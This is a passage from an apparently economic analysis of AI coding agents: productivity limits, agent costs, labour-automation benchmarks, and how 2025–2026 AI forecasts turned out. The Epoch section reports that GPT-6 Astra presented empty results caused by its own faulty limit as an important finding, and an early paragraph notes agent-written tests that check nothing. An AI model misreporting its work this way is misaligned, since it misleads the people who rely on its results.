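Agents can also write tests, but a test is only useful if it fails when the code is wrong. Bhati describes a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on those they solved. Many of the tests showed what the program did without checking whether it was right. Meta got better results by filtering its AI-generated tests. In one evaluation, 75% built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had reached. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests recommended to them after filtering.

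Coding tools do not save the time lost to unclear requirements and slow releases. The wholesaler's developer still has to ask the finance department how Irish customers want their tax rounded. Itaú's AI tools also did not shorten the wait for the bank's approval.

### The limit set by the rest of the job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by that part's share of the total running time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites his argument in a framework for AI-assisted work. The same reasoning applies to a developer's week, since faster coding saves time only on the hours spent coding.

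If coding takes up a share p of working time and becomes s times faster, the same work takes (1 − p) + p/s of the original time. With p at 30% and s at 2, that is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the work takes 15% less time. Output per hour is then 1/0.85 times its original level, an increase of about 18%. If coding took no time, the other 70% of the job would remain, and output per hour would be 1/0.70 times its original level, an increase of about 43%.

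The share of their time developers spend coding depends on what counts as coding. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers at Microsoft reported spending about 11% of their week coding, slightly less than they spent in meetings. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported 29%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure of over 60%, which includes related work such as debugging.

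| Coding as a share of working time | Rise in output per hour if coding is twice as fast | If coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 18% | 43% |
| 60% | 43% | 150% |

These figures depend on people spending saved time on the rest of the job, which they often can't do in a team with separate roles. Suppose the wholesaler's developers finish 20 changes a week and its two testers can check 22. However fast coding gets, the company can release at most 10% more changes until somebody else helps test.

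### Why the 30% isn't fixed

Under Amdahl's law, the work a tool doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, but agents now do much more than write code. The 21 developers spent 29% of their time writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. If an agent doubled the speed of all three, output per hour would rise by about 36%, compared with 17% if it doubled only the speed of writing code. Developers might also need fewer meetings, as Itaú's engineer did.

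People also do more of a task when it takes less time. In 1988 John Gustafson answered Amdahl by observing that users who get a faster computer tend to run bigger problems on it. If a developer still spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding, but at twice the speed, the week's output is equal to 24 hours of coding at the old speed plus 28 hours of other work, or 52 hours in total, a 30% increase. Like METR's measure of speed on new tasks, this calculation counts the extra code at full value, even if nobody wants it.

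The rest of the job can also take longer. If an agent saves the developer six hours of coding but its output takes three extra hours to review, the 18% gain shrinks to 8%. So Amdahl's law is useful for checking claims that developers are ten times as productive because code is written ten times as fast, but it is poor at forecasting results for a company that is reorganising its work around agents.

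### Finished work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid work to a professional standard. Its 240 freelance projects cover many kinds of work besides software and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each. According to The Decoder, 358 freelancers supplied the projects, and people compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The main score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

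When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a top score of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

The value of such a score depends on what it costs to find the failures. Suppose a client tries an agent first on every $600 project, pays $20 for the attempt and $100 for someone to check it, and hires a freelancer at full price whenever the agent fails:

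| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| No agent | $600 |
| 2.5% | $705 |
| 15.8% | $625 |
| 41.3% | $472 |

At these invented prices, using the agent wasted money until its success rate passed 20%, after which it began to save a lot. Companies that tested agents in early 2026 and gave up may have made the right decision at the time, but it may no longer have been right by November. However, a freelance project has a written brief and a clear end, while an employee often has to work out what the brief should be and maintain the result for years.

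Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on that messier kind of work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

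Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because someone would have to find and fix the faults before the work could be used. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The code ran, but the model reported the empty answers as an important finding about the AI systems it was testing.

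Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Progress on this kind of test may bring sudden savings. If a model's score on a report rises from 65% to 80%, someone still has to read and correct the report, though there is less to fix. Once the model's reports are reliably good enough, that person can do something else. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts. It dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates them in its daily work.

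### What agents cost and when they pay

A coding tool breaks even when the working time it saves is worth as much as its price. For a developer who costs $150,000 a year, a $200 monthly subscription comes to $2,400 a year, or 1.6% of the developer's cost, so the tool has to save 38 minutes in a 40-hour week. At $2,000 a month, it has to save 16% of the developer's time, or more than six hours a week.

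Actual bills have risen quickly. At He and colleagues' company, average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026:

| Monthly cost per developer | Source of the figure | Working time the tool must save |
|---|---|---|
| $42 | He and colleagues, July 2025 | 0.3% |
| $200 | Example | 1.6% |
| $856 | He and colleagues, April 2026 | 6.8% |
| $2,000 | Example | 16% |

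The April bill looks affordable for what the company got. Developers opened an average of 44 pull requests that month. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had multiplied the number by 1.46, so about 14 of the 44 were extra, at a cost of $61 each. Without AI, a developer costing $12,500 a month would have produced 30, at more than $400 each. This comparison leaves out the time colleagues spent on reviews, and the extra requests may have been worth less than the others. The margin would also be much smaller at the wholesaler, because in the company's older repositories the estimated gain from adopting AI was 12% and could have been due to chance.

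Some of the rise in spending comes from paying by use. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. An agent sends its growing prompt back to the model at every step, so the model has read most of its input before, and rereading can cost as little as $0.20 per million tokens. If the agent fixing the wholesaler's invoices reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 5 million over 50 steps and writes 30,000, the bill is $1.60 + $1.00 + $1.20 = $3.80. That is about the cost of three minutes' work by a developer paid $150,000 a year. Without the discount for rereading, the bill would be nearly $43.

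Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. If all of those tokens had been rereads at Fable 5.2's discounted price, they would have cost about $56,000. The true cost was probably somewhere in between, and either amount would be hard to justify for one person's routine maintenance work.

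Companies can limit the bill with cheaper models. Anthropic itself recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A spending cap is simpler. With a cap of $500 a month per developer, for example, the tool never has to save more than 4% of a $150,000 developer's time to cover its cost. The company in the study by He and colleagues set no token limits, which helps to explain the twentyfold rise.

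A flat cap may restrict the developers who benefit most, though. In the same company, the quarter of developers who used AI most were producing about three times as many pull requests by their ninth month, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of high output, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. A manager could still let developers exceed the cap if they can show what the extra spending produces.

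Bhati cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. For an American developer, that would be roughly 14 times the $856 bill. Spending has risen faster than that before, but the price per token is falling (Fable 5.1 cost 25% more than Fable 5.2), and few employers would keep paying unless output rose too.

The break-even point is higher for many ordinary companies, partly because they pay developers less. Token prices are much the same everywhere, so where a developer costs $40,000 a year, the tool has to save 26% of the developer's time to cover an $856 monthly bill. The wholesaler also pays the same salaries whether its developers are busy or not. If only half of the time saved goes into work the company values, the tool has to save twice as much time, or nearly 14% for a $150,000 developer with the same monthly bill.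 To turn the time into money, the wholesaler has to hire fewer contractors, cancel a software subscription, collect payments sooner or sell more cement.

### From one company to the whole economy

Hulten's theorem gives a quick estimate of how much national productivity rises when an activity becomes cheaper. The gain is roughly the activity's share of the economy multiplied by its percentage cost saving. If an activity uses 2% of a country's resources and becomes 10% cheaper, it frees 0.2% of the country's resources for other uses.

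*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, breaks the economic gain from AI into four factors: the share of all wages paid for tasks AI can do, the fraction of those tasks where using AI makes economic sense, the share of national income that goes to workers (about 65%), and the time saved per task.

Official wage data supply the first number for software development. *Software Developers*, a page of US government figures, lists 1,687,890 developers in May 2025 with an average wage of $148,100, or $250 billion in total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives an average of $69,770 for all workers and implies about 156 million jobs, or $10.9 trillion in wages. Developers therefore earn about 2.3% of American wages. Multiplying by 65% gives roughly 1.5% of national income. If every developer used agents, the theorem would predict these gains:

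| Developers' time saved | Gain in national productivity |
|---|---|
| 15% (coding is 30% of the job and twice as fast) | 0.22% |
| 30% (the same coding is instant) | 0.44% |
| 50% (the whole job is twice as fast) | 0.74% |

Each of these gains is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so even the largest, spread over five years, would add only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. Tool costs reduce the gains further. If the tools cost 6.8% of developers' pay, a 15% saving shrinks to about 8% and the national gain to 0.12%. Coding agents could therefore transform the daily work of nearly every developer in the country and barely affect national productivity statistics.

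The theorem works best for small changes. It can badly understate the gains from large ones because it counts only savings on work that people already do. Suppose the wholesaler hasn't built a stock-forecasting tool because it would cost £30,000 and be worth only £20,000. If agents halve the cost, the company builds it and gains £5,000, none of which appears in a calculation based on last year's software budget. If the price of software halved across the economy and people bought four times as much as a result, the gain would be about 1.5% of national income, twice the last figure in the table.

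The wage data also leave out everyone who writes code under another job title, such as an accountant who automates a spreadsheet. Software can also benefit other industries by more than its price. For example, a better stock forecast may save the wholesaler's customers time without their paying for it. But the estimate is too high if developers can't use the time they save because their work is waiting for a tester or an approval.

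Gains inside ordinary companies may be slow to appear in official statistics. Statisticians mostly value software that a company builds for itself by what it cost to make, which is largely wages. If a wholesaler's developers build twice as much for the same pay, the recorded value of their software may barely change, and the benefit appears only when the company sells more or spends less elsewhere.

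## Forecasts for 2025-2026 and how they turned out

Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated how far it would come by the end of 2026. Models improved at coding and mathematics faster than nearly everyone predicted, and the companies selling them earned more than predicted. The heads of AI companies tended to expect too much, especially in how AI would change work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025. That roughly came true at Anthropic, though perhaps some months late, but not at ordinary companies. Few forecasters expected AI to have raised national output much by now, and it hasn't.

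### Was AI writing 90% of code?

In a talk on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, decide its overall design and judge whether it was secure. He had a commercial interest in AI coding, since his company had released Claude Code as a research preview the month before.

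The forecast changed as people retold it. Three days after the talk, Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had predicted AI would write 90% of "all the code produced". By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing the claim as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which is much easier to fulfil. Amodei never specified whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", so he may have been thinking mainly of Anthropic.

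Fortune judged that Amodei's forecast for code had largely come true at Anthropic. But Fortune wrote this ten months after the talk, so it doesn't show that the company got there by September 2025. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a long-run trend, but it is several times longer than the three to six months he had allowed for code.

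The forecast that AI would write 90% of code failed in ordinary companies. In Stack Overflow's survey in the summer of 2025, 47% of respondents used AI tools daily. Even if AI had written all of their code and none of anyone else's, each daily user would have had to produce about ten times as much code as each of the others for AI's share to reach 90%. In February 2026, the median public project with visible agent commits had traces of agents in only 6.7% of its commits. According to the news brief about JetBrains' latest annual survey, only somewhat more than half of agent users relied on AI for over 60% of their development tasks.

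AI can write a large share of a company's code even if few of its developers have changed how they work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who have adopted every kind of AI tool write about 17 times as many lines as they otherwise would. Suppose the wholesaler's four developers who delegate most of their code each produce 17 lines for every line that each of their 46 colleagues writes by hand. AI would then account for about 60% of the company's new code, although 92% of its developers still wrote their own. If an ordinary company ever did measure 90%, the figure might reflect the large output of a few developers.

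### Forecasts of what AI could do

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

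Todd included his own forecasts, which were mostly higher than other people's and still too low:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
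| The same | 6 hours (Todd) | On track in October 2026 |

He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He also misread test scores. On the curve that these scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first and then expects 10% to become 12% will guess far too low.

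Todd has a stake in the answer because he published an article in March 2025 arguing there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. But his numbers are specific, and he reports where he was wrong. The larger limitation is that the capability questions he scored are about well-defined tests. A model's score on a programming test can rise from 23% to 53% while someone at the wholesaler still has to find out which customers want their tax rounded by line.

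Well-known predictions fared worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, the website had settled five and counted only one as correct, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei's 90% prediction was among the four misses. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, which often attract attention because they are extreme, while Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts by panels of people who had little to gain from attention. AI forecasts can therefore look far too optimistic or far too cautious, depending on which ones are collected.

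Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. By that rule, the latest date for Amodei's forecast to come true is September 2026. Anthropic met that deadline comfortably, but ordinary companies almost certainly didn't.

### Adoption and cancelled projects

Forecasters also underestimated adoption, though by less. Most of the panel Todd joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd himself forecast 12% by 2027 and thinks that could still be right. These figures cover all kinds of work, so the share for software would be much higher.

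Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. By that summer, 14% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used agents daily, so the verdict is harsh if he meant only that some people would use them at work. It is fair if he meant that agents would noticeably change what companies produce, since nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity that winter.

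The research firm Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology, so it gains from both excitement and worry about new products. In August 2025 it predicted that up to 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). Because the forecast says "up to", almost any low result would fit it, even 6%. It also counts applications rather than users, so the wholesaler's accounting package would count if an update added an agent, even if nobody ever opened the agent. McKinsey's finding that about two in ten organisations were scaling coding agents in 2026 doesn't measure the share of applications with agents, so it can't show whether Gartner was right.

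In its other, gloomier forecast from 2025, Gartner expected companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. In The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, a Gartner analyst explains that the models of the time couldn't pursue complex business goals on their own or follow detailed instructions for long. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them.

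The forecast's deadline is a year away, and part of its reasoning looks weaker now that agents have improved. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% between October 2025 and November 2026. But better agents don't guarantee fewer cancellations, because they also make projects cheaper to start. A company that tries ten ideas and keeps five has cancelled half of them, perhaps sensibly. Anyone checking the forecast in 2028 will have to decide whether a two-week trial counts as a project. The forecast also covers every kind of agent, including those for customer service, and a wholesaler that lets its developers subscribe to Claude Code may never have set up a project.

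Gartner's two forecasts can both be true. If companies go from 100 agent projects to 800 and cancel 40% of them, they still have 480.

### Revenue came in early

Revenue forecasts are easier to check than adoption forecasts, because companies count their sales. They usually concern annualised revenue, which multiplies recent sales up to a full year. These are the ones Todd discusses:

| Forecaster | Annualised revenue expected | Outcome |
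|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Todd | $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Perhaps too high, in his view |

The $65 billion figure fits Anthropic's third-quarter results, which the company published in November as it prepared to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, an annual rate of $68 billion.

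| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The 2025 total comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The figure for early 2026 is the nine-month total of $33.2 billion in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) minus the other two quarters.

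Revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, from $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 51%, so they explain only a little of the slowdown.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to buying computing power on short-term contracts, which costs much more than buying it on multi-year contracts. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

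Judging by its spending commitments, Anthropic expects to grow a great deal. MarketWatch reports that it owes $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. From October 2027, the payments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it can't be sure of growing at all, but companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

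AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. The combined forecast came true early largely because Anthropic grew so fast, and a forecast for OpenAI alone might have been too high.

### Which customers pay

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch. This breakdown doesn't separate coding from other work, because a company can use tokens to fix its invoicing software or to answer customers' emails.

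The best clue to coding's share of revenue is the gap in spending between developers and other users. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that users of Claude's enterprise version who don't write code average less than $75 a month. At the software company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, more than eleven times as much. If a firm had 50 developers and 500 office staff all using Claude at those rates, the developers would be 9% of the users and account for at least 53% of the bill. The company in the study was unusually enthusiastic, so the typical gap is probably smaller, but developers are still likely to bring in a much larger share of revenue than their share of users.

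Rijo also reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 with Anthropic. Ten developers at $856 a month each would spend that much in a year, so a company doesn't have to be huge to be one of them. But 11,900 is about 1% of the number of businesses the Census Bureau samples each year for BTOS, and Anthropic's customers come from all over the world. Revenue can therefore grow very fast even if most firms spend little or nothing.

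Anthropic's customers also include software companies that build its models into their own products. If the wholesaler pays for Copilot and a developer chooses a Claude model in it, part of the money may go to Anthropic even though the wholesaler isn't its customer. A start-up may be paying with its investors' money, long before it makes a profit. The published totals don't show how much comes from software companies, start-ups or ordinary companies.

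### What revenue can't show

Revenue shows that customers were willing to pay, but not what they got for the money. If the wholesaler spends $500 per developer on agents in March, or $25,000 in all, Anthropic records the same revenue whether the agents do $60,000 worth of useful work or build dashboards that nobody opens. The customer may not know which happened either. Many companies have set aside money to experiment with AI, and managers can reasonably spend it to find out whether a tool works.

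Paying by the token weakens the link further. An agent that fails, tries again and succeeds costs more than one that succeeds at once, so a worse result can bring in more revenue. Revenue can also fall while the customer gets just as much value. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. With the cheaper model, the wholesaler would pay Anthropic $15,000 instead of $25,000 for exactly the same work.

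An agent's work can also be worth far more than its price. An agent might fix the wholesaler's tax rounding for under $4, which could persuade a customer to release tens of thousands of dollars in withheld payments. Competition between AI companies tends to push prices towards the cost of computing, and customers keep any value above that.

Estimates based on workers' willingness to pay have similar problems. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had an AI model estimate the salaries, some people offered more than their whole wage, and it was asking employees about a benefit that goes mostly to their employers.

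Renewals would be better evidence of value than first purchases. A company may buy a tool out of curiosity, but it is less likely to renew for that reason alone after seeing a year of bills. Much of Anthropic's revenue is less than a year old, so many renewal decisions are still to come.

### What executives and developers expect next

Executives expect AI to do more for their firms than it has so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues from the winter of 2025–26, executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected an average of 2.25%.

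| Executives' average expectation over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

About half of the expected gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees, asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives make the hiring decisions, so their answers probably deserve more weight, though they may find it easier to imagine cuts than new kinds of work.

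The executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so most of the improvement would have to come from firms that already used it, either by using it for more work or by getting more out of it. Executives at larger and better-paying firms expected the biggest productivity gains, and executives in wholesale and retail were among those expecting larger job losses.

Most of these people have no AI product to sell, so they are more reliable sources than vendors. But a manager who has approved a budget for AI has a reason to expect good results from it. The forecast covers the three years to about the end of 2028, so the 0.5% gain over the past three years that the Bank of England reported in November 2026 comes too early to show whether the forecast is right. The expected gain of 1.4% over three years is less than 0.5% a year, which a firm could easily miss among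 changes in prices and orders.

Technical workers in METR's survey instead estimated how much AI multiplied the value of their work. Their median estimate was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. These figures rise by 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the respondents expected progress to slow. Todd's scorecard suggests that people tend to underestimate what models will be able to do. But these respondents may have overestimated what they had already gained, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

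Nobody can judge the 2.5x forecast before March 2027, and repeating the survey then would only partly settle whether it was right. If respondents overstate their gains by the same proportion every year, they could report 2.5x when the true figure was 1.5x. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their later estimates match their own forecast.

The two groups' expectations, 1.4% and 2.5x, are closer than they look. If the wholesaler has 2,000 employees and its 50 developers go from 2x to 2.5x, then 2.5% of the workforce delivers 25% more, a gain of about 0.6% for the whole company.

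### National output

Economists' estimates differ far more than the executives' do. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, made the best-known sceptical estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using Hulten's theorem, he multiplied the share of the economy where AI would be worth using within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. This gave a gain of at most 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. He lowered the estimate to under 0.53% because he expected AI to save less on the harder tasks it would also have to take on.

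Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that earns money when technology companies raise capital, made the best-known optimistic estimate in 2023. It thought generative AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the decade after companies widely adopted it. In August 2025 the bank estimated that full adoption of AI would raise labour productivity in rich countries by about 15%. That is close to its earlier forecast, since an extra 1.5% a year compounds to 16% over ten years.

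The figures for 2025 and 2026 could not disprove either estimate. Acemoglu's implies a gain of less than 0.07% a year, far too small to detect in national statistics. Goldman expects gains to begin only after wide adoption, so it could attribute a flat year to the fact that most firms hadn't yet adopted AI widely.

The assumptions can be checked sooner. Acemoglu took his estimate of cost savings from studies of two AI tools that came before agents, one that helped people write and one that helped them answer customers' questions. Agents can do more kinds of work and save more time on some of them. If the share of the economy affected and the cost saving were both twice as large, his method would give 2.6% instead of 0.66%. That would still be much less than Goldman expects, and most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how many tasks companies will find worth handing over.

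Not everyone at AI companies expects an economic boom. In March 2025, less than three weeks after Amodei's forecast about code, his fellow co-founder Jack Clark recorded an interview with a more cautious view. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) describes him as "relatively bearish" on growth from AI. His view is more persuasive than the same view from an outside critic, because his company benefits when investors expect a boom.

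Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and reports that there have been none.

### Why faster progress didn't show up in most firms

Todd's own record shows that a forecaster can be surprised by the technology but not by the economy. Test scores, revenue and average productivity are different things to forecast, and each depends on more people than the last. A laboratory can raise a test score by itself. Revenue depends on some thousands of customers willing to spend heavily. Average productivity rises only if a large share of all firms use the tool on work that matters to them and then do something useful with the time they save.

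The amounts are also small next to the economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about a third of a per cent of American output, and the customers are spread around the world. Even if they got work worth twice what they paid, their net gain of $100 billion would be hard to see in any country's productivity figures.

By Todd's figures, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If each of those tasks took a tenth less time, which is only a guess, AI saved about 0.6% of all working time, close to the productivity gain that British firms reported. On that estimate, a model could become several times better at hard programming problems in a year, but the time saved nationally would change very little unless people also used it for more of their work.

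If AI assists with 12% of tasks in 2027, as Todd forecast, and saves a fifth of the time on each, it would save 2.4% of working time, four times the earlier figure. Whether firms then report the gains that American executives expect would depend on how people used that time, roughly one hour a week.
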